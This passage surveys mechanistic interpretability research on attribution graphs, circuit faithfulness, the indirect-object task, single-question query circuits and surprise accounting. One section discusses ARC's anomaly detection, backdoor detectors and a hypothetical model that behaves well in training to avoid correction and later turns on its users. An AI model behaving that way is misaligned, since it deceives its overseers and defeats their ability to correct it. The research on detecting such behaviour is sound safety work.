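Ameisen and colleagues also measured faithfulness more broadly. They switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on other features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the predicted order was exactly right. They then made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the two had responded fairly similarly, but the discrepancies grew over the following layers, so long chains in a graph deserve less trust than short ones.

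*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, describes a more specific problem with a transcoder trained on a small network whose workings were already known. The network calculated its answer in several steps, but the transcoder could reproduce its behaviour with a set of one-step links. The usual training penalty on active features encourages this. Preliminary evidence suggests similar discrepancies in real language models, where transcoders that imitate one layer at a time sometimes imply a very different circuit for the same behaviour than cross-layer transcoders do.

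In the Dallas graph, such an error would turn part of the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin into a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The direct link is therefore more suspect than the two-step path, since some of it could be an artefact. Inhibiting "Dallas" doesn't show whether it is, because that weakens both paths.

### What recurs

Each feature in the graph responds to many texts. The weight between two features has one component that is the same for every prompt and another that depends on where the model attends. The error nodes and attention patterns are specific to this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore call the graph only "locally valid", and would ultimately like to find circuits that hold across all inputs.

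The explanation therefore uses general parts to trace the path to one particular output, much as Glennan used general facts about moving trucks to explain one collision. But the route through Texas may also recur. The Oakland graph has different features in the same arrangement, from city to state to capital, so at that level of description both graphs show the same mechanism.

Two matching graphs are weak evidence that a pattern recurs. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tested 100 such questions on Gemma-2-2B. The intermediate step was a US state in half of them and a country in the other half. Their software found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 cases, and the researchers found such features by hand in two more. Suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the correct answer and amplifying them raised it, even on questions the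 model had first got wrong. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that earlier studies found very similar two-step circuits in Claude and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

The two-step route thus seems to meet Andersen's requirement that a mechanism recur. The shortcut is much narrower, because it connects one city to one answer. An explanation limited to what recurs across cities would leave out the shortcut, even if it helped produce "Austin".

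The features are also less general than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature that promoted the word was active on only some. Larger transcoders tended to have even more specific features. Some of the apparent generality of a group like "say Austin" therefore comes from people grouping the features together. Two prompts may also use the same mechanism through different features, so Lindsey and colleagues regard the generality they can detect as a lower bound. Conversely, broad labels can make different mechanisms look alike.

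### Where the method falls short

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they say that even those reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs are already simplified, and the diagrams simplify them further. The failure rate matters more to someone who wants to know why a model gave one particular answer than to researchers studying models in general, who can move on when a graph is unreadable.

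Some graphs fail because error nodes hide the computation. When Haiku refused a garbled request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back through them. Others fail because they show only active features, and an output may depend on a feature the model suppressed.

Holding attention fixed causes another common failure. Given a prompt that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku adds "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain why the model's attention went there. When asked to choose the year World War II ended from three options, the model correctly answers "B". The graph traces this to the "B" in the list but leaves out how the model identified the correct option. Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs "essentially useless".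 The Dallas graph is informative because its crucial steps lie mostly in the MLP layers.

### Explaining attention

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. Each attention layer contains many attention heads, which work in parallel. A head gives each token a score for every earlier token and draws most information from the tokens with the highest scores. The score depends on the model's activity at both tokens, and the researchers can describe both as sums of features. Apart from some terms for errors and constants, the score is then a sum over pairs of features:

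score = sum of (activity of feature i at the current token × activity of feature j at the earlier token × the head's weight for that pair)

The largest terms show what made the head attend to a token. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph, so they know which heads to examine.

In the Aunt Sally prompt, some heads pass information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", which marks "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles, and copy "Sally". When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the calculation of these heads' scores, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

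In the multiple-choice prompt, the attention heads respond to features that mark an answer as correct. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. These results explain how the model selected the option marked as correct. They only partly explain how it identified 1945 as the right year, because error nodes obscured some of the earlier steps.

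The same heads can play similar roles on very different prompts. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and found some heads that respond when a thing and its stated property match and others that respond when they clash. They had expected the model to work out the colour and compare it with the one in the question. The same heads also distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones.

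The extension makes other parts of the graph harder to interpret. It takes its features from networks that describe the model's activity at each layer but don't imitate the MLP calculations. Effects through the MLP layers are no longer simple sums, so an explanation of them may hold only for the prompt being studied. A head's attention to one token also depends on the scores of all the others, and researchers still have to search by hand for whatever kept those scores low.

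### Automating the reading

Reading a graph takes an experienced researcher one to two hours, and follow-up experiments take longer. Patel and colleagues give much of this work to a language model, GPT-5 mini, which describes each feature from example texts and sorts the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the automatic groups were at least as easy to interpret as the human ones, in tests where a language model matched features and texts to the groups' descriptions. On arithmetic prompts, however, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

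Arora and colleagues group neurons by what they do rather than by descriptions of texts. They record which input words activate each neuron and which output words it promotes, then group neurons with similar records. In the Dallas task, they tested descriptions of these groups by having a language model predict the records from them. Machine-written descriptions predicted which inputs mattered about as well as human ones, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. The machine-written descriptions were better at predicting effects on the output, with 0.81 against 0.65.

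Automatic reading also makes it practical to search for interesting outputs. Patel and colleagues processed 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, used a language model to narrow the resulting graphs to 10, and judged two of them interesting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model added "Fork". Features for rivers were active, although the text had not mentioned water. When allowed to continue, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it was planning ahead.

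*Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, uses AI agents that follow the arrows in a graph to answer plain-language questions, such as whether irrelevant features drove a prediction. On three safety-related tasks, the agents matched or outperformed task-specific methods that did not use the graph.

These tools make graphs easier to read, but they cannot recover a step that is missing from the graph. In one of Patel and colleagues' 100 questions, the pruned graph contained no features for the intermediate place, so neither the software nor a person could have found the step there.

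## "John gave a drink to": does one task use one circuit?

An attribution graph, like the one for the Dallas prompt, describes how a model handled one prompt. Earlier work usually looked for a single circuit behind a whole task. In the most studied task, the model has to continue a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, because John is giving the drink.

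*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and carries out a procedure that a person could follow: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first and pass on the information that the name is repeated. At the end of the sentence, other heads use this information to turn attention away from "John". Heads called name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The circuit also includes heads that lower the model's preference for the correct answer and heads that act as backups. When the researchers disabled all the name movers at once, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5 percent, because the backups took over the copying.

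### What an average can hide

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. They measured success as the score of the correct name minus the score of the other name, which averaged 3.56. To test the circuit on its own, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with the same grammar but three different names. Because no name is repeated in those sentences, the replaced heads could no longer help to pick out "Mary". The circuit alone produced 87 percent of the original difference.

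Averaging assumes that the same heads do the same job on every prompt. If a head raises the score of the correct name by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, its average effect is zero and it looks irrelevant. Averaging can also hide errors in the faithfulness figure. If the full model produces a difference of 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit produces 7 on one and 1 on the other, the averages match even though the circuit is off by 3 both times.

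According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit also consistently recovered more of the model's behaviour when the prompt named the giver first ("John and Mary ... John ... Mary") than when it named the recipient first ("Mary and John ... John ... Mary"). These patterns are called BABA and ABBA, where B is the giver and A is the recipient.

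However, averaging may not be the main cause of the variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes searches for a separate circuit for each prompt and concludes that most of the variation has another source. Part of the difficulty is that faithfulness can change erratically when it is measured on a single prompt. In one case, the error was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 connections but rose to about 80 when the researchers allowed more connections, which should have made the circuit more accurate. A bad score on one prompt is therefore weaker evidence against a task circuit than it seems.

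### Must an explanation cover other prompts?

Someone asking about one output might still prefer a circuit traced for that prompt alone. Whether such a circuit could count as a mechanistic explanation depends on the definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a strict one with four conditions.

The explanation must be about the model, so it covers the probability of "Mary" and leaves out any random draw that follows. It must refer to real things inside the model, which excludes fictions that only help people predict its behaviour. It must be causal, with an unbroken chain of steps from input to output. Finally, it must be falsifiable, meaning it makes predictions that a test could prove wrong.

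None of these conditions refers to other prompts. The causal condition even rules out explanations that only cite a general law. Falsifiability comes closest to requiring recurrence, since people usually test predictions on new cases. But a researcher can predict the effect of switching off a certain head and rerunning the same prompt, and that prediction can fail.

Recurrence enters their account in other places. They think that what needs explaining about a network is how it generalises, and they define explanatory faithfulness over a distribution of inputs. That distribution could contain a single prompt, though this would hardly serve their aim. In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list virtues that make one valid explanation better than another. One is co-explanation, the ability to account for several observations together:

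co-explanation = log (probability of all the observations together ÷ product of their separate probabilities)

Suppose an explanation gives each of two outputs a probability of 0.5 but implies that they always occur together. Their joint probability is 0.5 and the product of their separate probabilities is 0.25, so the co-explanation is log 2, or about 0.69. With only one output, the joint probability equals the product, so the co-explanation is always zero. An explanation of one output can therefore be valid on this account, but its co-explanation can be above zero only if somebody also applies it to other outputs.

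*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) discusses a narrow definition that requires causal mechanisms, which it describes as functions governed by "lawlike regularities" that turn causes into effects. A function can be regular in this sense even if it receives a particular combination of inputs only once. Glennan's ephemeral mechanisms are regular in this sense too.

Some researchers want an even narrower definition, which requires a circuit to include a complete causal path from input to output. Wang and colleagues' circuit would not qualify, because they did not trace what the MLP layers contribute, and the model cannot do the task without those layers. A circuit for a single prompt could still meet this definition.

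### Tracing one forward pass

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit for each prompt using only the model's weights and the numbers it computes in one forward pass. The method doesn't need a second network that approximates the model or a second prompt for comparison.

The method works backwards from the components that directly affect the score of the correct name. If one of these is an attention head, the next step is to find out why it attended to, say, "Mary". The model's activity at each token is a running sum of what earlier components have added, and each head reads this sum along a limited number of directions. The researchers use the word "signal" for what one component adds along one of these directions. Each signal raises or lowers the head's score for each token by a definite amount.

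Software ranks the signals by how much they contribute to the head's attention to "Mary", allowing for competition from other tokens. It then removes them in that order until the attention falls below a threshold, which for this task is 2.5 times an equal share. With ten tokens, an equal share is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.25. Suppose the head's score for "Mary" is 4, made up of signals worth 2, 1.5 and 0.5, and its score for every other token is 0. Softmax turns the scores into shares of attention.

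| Signals removed | Score for "Mary" | Share of attention on "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.86 |
| The largest | 2 | 0.45 |
| The two largest | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The software stops at this point and records the two largest signals as the causes of the head's attention. It then repeats the procedure for any attention heads that produced those signals, until it has no more attention to trace.

This test shows why a head attended where it did, but not why the model gave its answer. Franco and colleagues therefore also removed the chosen signals from the running model. This changed its performance on the task substantially, whereas removing random signals had much weaker effects. These interventions were small compared with those in the Dallas experiments, so they are less likely to have pushed the model into a state it never normally enters. However, the method does not trace what caused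 an MLP layer to produce a signal, so these circuits have gaps too.

The circuits are much smaller than those from an earlier version of the method, which averaged 639 connections in GPT-2 Small and 7,086 in Gemma-2-2B.

| Model | Average components | Average connections | Signals with a reliable short description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 85 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 76 | 147 | 50% |
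| Gemma-2-2B | 87 | 215 | 31% |

The components include MLP layers and the model's initial token representations, so these numbers can't be compared directly with Wang and colleagues' 26 heads.

A language model read texts in which a signal was strong and proposed a short label for the signal. A language model then judged whether the label fitted those texts and a random selection of others. The researchers counted a label as reliable if the judge accepted it significantly more often for the strong examples than for the random ones. Even a vague label can pass this test, but the labels for more than two thirds of the signals in Gemma-2-2B failed.

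### Families of prompts

Franco and colleagues had a separate circuit for each prompt, so they could check whether the task has one circuit or several. They measured the distance between two circuits as the proportion of their connections that were not shared, counting two connections as the same only if they used the same direction. If two circuits have 150 connections each and share 100 of them, they have 200 distinct connections in total. Half of the 200 are not shared, so the distance is 0.5.

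The circuits in GPT-2 Small fell into two clear groups, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts. Whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then" made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller groups that matched differences in the prompts' wording.

To find out how the two groups differed in GPT-2 Small, the researchers compared the most typical circuit from each. The BABA prompt was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads added a signal to "Kelly" that the software labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and this signal led one of Wang and colleagues' name movers to attend to "Kelly". In an ABBA prompt, the correct name comes first, so it cannot be the second item, and the same name mover relied on more general signals about sentence structure instead.

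The labels come from a language model, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. But they fit an earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that the position of the first "John" affected the name movers' attention more than the name itself did. If the labels are right, "discard the name that occurs twice" correctly predicts the answer in both formats but leaves out a difference in how the model reaches it.

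Because the researchers wrote the prompts from templates, they were more likely to find groups. But the templates alone cannot explain why one model's circuits divided by name order and another's by wording. No one could have known from the prompts alone which ones would fall into the same group.

Evidence on whether circuits transfer between formats is less clear. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses an automated method to find circuits on one format, then measures their faithfulness on both. In GPT-2, a circuit found on ABBA prompts scored −0.12 on ABBA and 0.20 on BABA, while a circuit found on BABA prompts scored −0.25 on ABBA and 0.12 on BABA. Both circuits scored higher on BABA, but all the scores are low, so they are weak evidence on whether each format needs its own circuit.

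Franco and colleagues also ran the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese on mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. The model used many of the same heads in every language, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. Languages with more similar grammar tended to have more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.83 across only six language pairs.

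In GPT-2 Small, the mechanism thus recurs across prompts, but more detailed descriptions of it apply to fewer of them. "A name mover copies the name it attends to" applies to the whole task. "A name mover attends to the second item in a pair" applies only to BABA prompts, and the exact strength of each signal may be specific to a single prompt. For someone who asks why the model wrote "Kelly", the family-level description seems the most useful, because it is more specific than the task circuit and researchers can still test it on other prompts.

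### A prompt without a family

Some prompts may produce a circuit unlike any other. Franco and colleagues' method could still trace it, and a researcher could test it by removing signals and rerunning the prompt. The signals might also have reliable descriptions, because those descriptions come from other texts. Such a circuit would be close to Glennan's ephemeral mechanism, and we would learn little from it about other prompts.

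A prompt may also seem to have no family only because nobody has written similar ones. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of their prompts, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 Small then preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent on the original prompts. The heads that normally respond to the second "John" also attended to the second "Mary", a behavior the published circuit does not cover. Using that circuit to explain one of these errors would mean applying it to prompts it was not built for. But researchers could easily produce many such prompts and trace them to see whether they form a family of their own.

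### Checking for the usual reasons

Some uses of explanation require recurrence. Paul Christiano described one in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on keeping AI systems under control.

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. In a set of trusted cases, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. In a new case, the model predicts that the cameras will show the diamond. It could predict this because the diamond is safe or because a thief will tamper with the cameras, and the predicted images may be identical either way. Christiano proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which means finding the explanation for the model's predictions in the trusted cases and checking whether it also accounts for the new one. If it doesn't, the system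 raises an alarm.

Anomaly detection usually looks for unusual inputs, but a model may process an ordinary input in an unusual way. For instance, a language model may write a story in which a character gets a fact wrong, either because the model lacks the right answer or because it represents the character as not knowing it.

The method needs many outputs that share an explanation in order to define what is normal. It would also tend to flag any output with a one-off cause, including a harmless one. Christiano acknowledges this problem. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, and the model later finds a clever way to stop a thief, the diamond is safe for a new reason. The detector may flag this defence as readily as tampering.

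Which prompts we flag also depends on how detailed the explanation is. If the trusted prompts were all ABBA, a detailed account of the usual mechanism could lead us to flag every BABA prompt, while "a name mover copied a name" would let them all pass. The same difficulty arises with a model that behaves well in training only to avoid correction and later turns on its users. Christiano hopes that different mechanisms would drive the good behaviour and the betrayal. But if we explain the good behaviour as "the model did whatever served its goals", the same explanation covers the betrayal.

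It is also hard to know what counts as one mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that common methods identify which features are active, whereas the weights implement the mechanisms. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes detectors that learned a model's normal internal activity, and tests them on models that answered differently depending on whether a prompt involved "Alice" or "Bob". It concludes that such detectors may be adequate for low-stakes uses but need to improve before high-stakes use.

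*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead makes many small changes to a model's weights and records how each change affects its performance on a new input and on a few trusted examples. If the model handles two inputs through the same mechanism, the effects on both should rise and fall together. A weak correlation with the trusted examples suggests that the model is using a different mechanism for the new input.

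They tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker trains into a model. For example, adding a checkerboard pattern to any picture might make the model label it an airplane. Across seven attacks on image models, the method scored an average of 0.93 on a measure of defence, and the next best method scored 0.83. In language models, the method rated a randomly chosen triggered output as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one at least 98 percent of the time. It worked even when attackers had disguised the model's internal activity.

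These results are strong, but a backdoor is an unusually clear case because someone deliberately added a second mechanism. In preliminary tests, the method also flagged images that were simply unlike the trusted ones. It can detect unfamiliar processing, but it does not solve Christiano's problem of telling harmless novelty from dangerous novelty.

Mechanistic anomaly detection now has a smaller place in the Alignment Research Center's programme, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists it as optional. ARC's executive director writes in *returning to arc* that the broader aim is to find mechanistic explanations of what networks do and use them to detect and address misalignment. According to *Low probability estimation*, the team has moved to theoretical work on simpler networks, including some with random weights. It is exploring the conjecture that anything people can estimate by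 running a network on random samples can be estimated at least as well from the network's structure.

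## One exam question: finding a circuit for a single answer

A medical exam question asks for the most likely cause of leg pain in a 35-year-old man with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. The pain gets worse when he puts weight on his legs. A language model gives a probability of 0.81 to option A, "avascular necrosis of the femoral head" (death of bone in the hip). *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) uses this example to introduce a circuit built for a single question. Run on its own, the circuit gives option A a probability of 0.56.

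A task circuit would be hard to find here because the question doesn't belong to an obvious task. It's easy to write a thousand similar sentences about John and Mary, but this question draws on anatomy, vocabulary and the format of multiple-choice tests. Wu and Barez also argue that a task circuit shows how a model exercises a skill rather than why it gave a particular answer.

Attribution graphs explain single prompts, but they rely on a second network that imitates the model. Wu and Barez object that such networks are often unfaithful to the model and take a lot of compute to train. A query circuit consists of the model's own attention heads and MLP layers and the connections between them. But these parts are coarser than features and don't have labels like "Texas", so Wu and Barez regard the two approaches as complementary.

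For exam questions, they mostly use Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with 386,713 connections. To see what a connection contributes, they replace its signal with the one it would carry for a corrupted question. The corrupted question keeps the four options but replaces the description of the patient with "Which is the most possible answer?"

Because of this replacement, the circuit explains why the model favoured A given this patient rather than given no patient at all. MIB, a benchmark for circuit methods, corrupts its questions differently, for instance by changing the option labels from letters to numbers. Wu and Barez point out that the resulting circuits mostly match answers to labels, so they explain something different.

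### Scoring a circuit on one question

Wu and Barez measure the model's preference for the correct option as its score minus the average score of the three wrong options. Call this preference M for the full model on the original question, B for the full model on the corrupted question, and C for the circuit on the original question. The usual measure of faithfulness is:

normalised faithfulness = (C − B) ÷ (M − B)

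A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 means that it does no better than the model without the real question. But nothing keeps the value between 0 and 1, and it can become very large when M and B are close together. Wu and Barez's alternative, Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF), starts from how far the circuit misses the model's preference:

NDF = 1 − |M − C| ÷ |M − B|, or 0 if the result is negative

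They compare the two measures on three marketing questions, using probabilities as the scores. The inputs below are rounded, so they don't reproduce the last two columns exactly.

| Connections in circuit | M | B | C | Old measure | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

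On the top question, the circuit recovered 215 percent of the model's performance by the old measure, even though the model leaned slightly away from the correct option and the circuit leaned towards it. NDF penalises a circuit equally for overshooting and undershooting. It gives this circuit a zero because the circuit missed M by 0.14, more than the 0.12 between M and B.

In the middle row, the model did better on the corrupted question than on the real one, so the circuit had no gain to recover. NDF does not remove this oddity, and the circuit still gets a respectable score of 0.68.

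NDF also checks only one number on one input, so in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms it measures behavioural faithfulness but not explanatory faithfulness.

### The best of ten

To build a circuit, Wu and Barez estimate how much each connection affects the preference and keep those with the highest estimates. Testing connections one at a time is accurate, but it took about five hours for a single prompt on GPT-2 Large. They instead use EAP-IG, which estimates all the effects together from how the output responds to tiny changes.

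This method works badly on a single question. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams, it needed about 100,000 connections to do better than a random selection. Wu and Barez blame noise in the estimates and the scoring of each connection separately. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise in a task circuit, which isn't possible with a single question. Separate scoring is a problem because if either of two connections can do a job alone, removing one changes nothing, so both look useless.

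They noticed, however, that a circuit built from a reworded prompt sometimes worked on the original when the original's own circuit did not. Their solution, best-of-N sampling, takes advantage of this:

1. Another language model, GPT-4o, writes nine paraphrases of the question.
2. Software scores every connection on each of the ten versions and builds a circuit of the same size from each set of scores.
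3. It runs all ten circuits on the original question and keeps the one with the highest NDF.

With 5,000 connections, or 1.3 percent of the model, the winning circuits had an average NDF of about 0.6 on MMLU questions, which Wu and Barez describe as recovering about 60 percent of the model's performance. Circuits built from the original wording alone needed about 200,000 connections to do as well. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuits with 5,000 connections, only 0.3 percent of the total, had an average NDF of 0.4 on astronomy questions.

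Picking the best of ten attempts would raise any method's score, so Wu and Barez did the same with random circuits. On astronomy questions, the best random circuit scored near 0.2 until it had more than 50,000 connections, which suggests that the estimates identify connections that matter. Removing the circuit and running the rest of the model is a less informative check, because the rest scored poorly whether the circuit itself was good or bad.

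The paraphrases bring some recurrence back into the explanation of a single answer, because the software uses other inputs to find a circuit that only has to work on the original question. For the John-and-Mary task, the "paraphrases" were other sentences from the same set. Wu and Barez compared the task circuit, one sentence's own circuit and five circuits from its paraphrases. Each of the seven had 500 connections, and 66 were common to all of them. Another 23 appeared in every circuit except the sentence's own, so someone who studied only that sentence would have missed them.

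The method seems to work partly because it gets ten attempts, not only because of recurrence. Averaging the scores from all ten versions, which favours connections that matter in every wording, did no better than using the original alone. Adding random noise to the original's scores also produced some small, faithful circuits, though paraphrases worked better.

### Using a circuit to reduce bias

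A person can't read 5,000 connections, so Wu and Barez tested whether a more faithful circuit is at least more useful. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "The doctor said that", which it tends to continue with "he". They selected the 50 prompts, out of 986, on which the model's output was most strongly biased toward the stereotypical pronoun. They built ten circuits for each, then kept the 32 prompts whose best circuit had an NDF above 0.8.

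They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a component's activity into features, to find gender-related features in the circuits. Setting the features found in the best circuits to zero reduced the gap between the scores of "he" and "she" by 0.81 on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst circuits. The reduction per feature was also about five times as large for the best circuits, so their larger total reduction was not only due to having more gender features.

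The effect on the probabilities was much smaller. Removing the features from the best circuits reduced the gap between the two pronouns by only 0.063, from 0.542. A high NDF therefore helps researchers choose where to intervene, but most of the bias remained afterward.

The circuit for "The doctor said that" also has a gap. One of its late MLP layers contains features related to women, but neither of the two components that feed into it does. Wu and Barez acknowledge that their circuits can omit important steps and that the feature labels can be wrong. Their method also works only for one-token answers, such as the letter "A", so it could not yet explain a written diagnosis.

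### Two correct readings of one network

Even a circuit with a perfect score may not be the only one that explains the behaviour. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several incompatible interpretations that fitted the same circuit. Starting with a proposed algorithm and looking for it inside the network also gave more than one answer. They had checked every candidate, so a better search would not have removed the ambiguity.

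*Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about this work, illustrates the problem with a network that computes XOR, so its output is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Units 1 and 2 each copy one input, and unit 3 is on only when both inputs are on. The output is on if unit 1 + unit 2 − 2 × unit 3 is greater than 0.5.

| Inputs that are on | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 1 + unit 2 − 2 × unit 3 | Output |
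|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| Only input 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | on |
| Only input 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | off |

A student called Alice subtracts unit 3 from each of the other units to get two signals, "input 1 but not input 2" and "input 2 but not input 1", and concludes that the output unit computes OR on them. Bob combines the same units into "at least one input" and "not both inputs", and concludes that the output unit computes AND on those. Both conclusions fit the arithmetic equally well.

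Interventions do not obviously settle which reading is right. Suppose both inputs are on and a researcher forces unit 3 off. The output comes on, as Alice's reading predicts, while Bob's "at least one input" signal takes the value 2, which is neither true nor false. If only input 1 is on and the researcher forces unit 3 on, the output goes off. Bob's signals are then all true or false, but one of Alice's becomes −1.

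A single output has even more candidate explanations. Two on/off inputs allow 16 possible rules, from "always off" to "always on". If we know only that the output is on when input 1 is on and input 2 is off, eight of these rules still fit, including "copy input 1". Knowing all four outputs leaves only XOR, although Alice and Bob can still disagree about how the network computes it. Similarly, a circuit in a language model that reproduces the answers to a hundred questions also reproduces the answer to any one of them, but a circuit that reproduces one answer may not reproduce the rest.

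The effects of changing a component are clearer for a single output than for a task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that, for a fixed input and a fixed replacement, changing one component has an exact effect that researchers can compute. Over many inputs, the effect varies. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across John-and-Mary prompts was often close to half of its average. When Méloux and colleagues repeatedly resampled the prompts and rebuilt the circuits for several models and tasks, two circuits for the same task had on average only 56 percent of their combined connections in common. Explaining a single output is still ambiguous because someone has to choose which connections to call the explanation.

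### Different circuits or different mechanisms?

The problem also occurs outside toy networks. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for John-and-Mary circuits and penalised the reuse of connections from circuits already found. One pair of circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96. Each circuit still scored the correct name higher than the wrong one on every test sentence when every connection outside it was set to zero.

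Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is only one of many valid mechanisms for a task. Their test may be too lenient to establish this. It checks only which of two names scores higher, so a circuit can pass without matching the model's probabilities. A search that rewards correct answers may also find a set of connections that can do the task but that the full model seldom uses.

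Different circuits can also implement the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to continue with "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. Although the circuits looked specialised and those for rare tokens were larger, connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 percent of their performance.

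Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests correctly showed that the circuits for the two rules worked differently. Makou and colleagues conclude that a difference in structure is not enough to show a difference in mechanism, and that researchers should try each circuit on the other's inputs. The same caution applies to the prompt families that Franco and colleagues found. It also means that someone with two rival circuits for one exam answer may need other questions to find out whether the circuits really differ in mechanism.

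### What a circuit costs

A search that can choose 5,000 connections from 386,713 has a great deal of freedom to find something that happens to work. The Alignment Research Center has proposed a way to charge explanations for this kind of freedom. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines it as:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

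The surprise of the explanation measures its arbitrary choices, meaning the details that could have been different. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who knows the explanation. Both are measured in bits, where an event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. A fair coin landing heads therefore has a surprise of 1 bit, and one of four equally likely options has a surprise of 2 bits.

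ARC works through an example of a logic circuit with eight on/off inputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations, which would be as surprising as 256 heads in a row.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR, which is TRUE three quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| One half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other, and an OR joins them | 23 | 0 | 23 |

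The best explanation needs 23 bits to describe the pattern of gates, but it accounts for 256 outputs. If someone asked only why the circuit gave TRUE for one particular combination, there would be just 1 bit of surprise to remove, so the same explanation would use more bits than it saved.

This accounting can be applied to an exam answer, using round numbers. The answer to a four-option question carries at most 2 bits of information. Suppose a model has 30,000 connections, roughly as many as GPT-2 Small, and a circuit uses 1.3 percent of them, or 390. There are about 2^3,000 ways to choose 390 connections from 30,000, so specifying the right ones takes about 3,000 bits. Even if the circuit made the answer certain, it would save only 2 bits. It would have to account for 1,500 such answers to save as many bits as it takes to specify.

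At the size of Wu and Barez's actual circuits, the list of connections takes about 38,500 bits, and the break-even point is more than 19,000 answers. Even if the target is the probabilities of all four options to three decimal places, rather than a single letter, it holds no more than about 30 bits.

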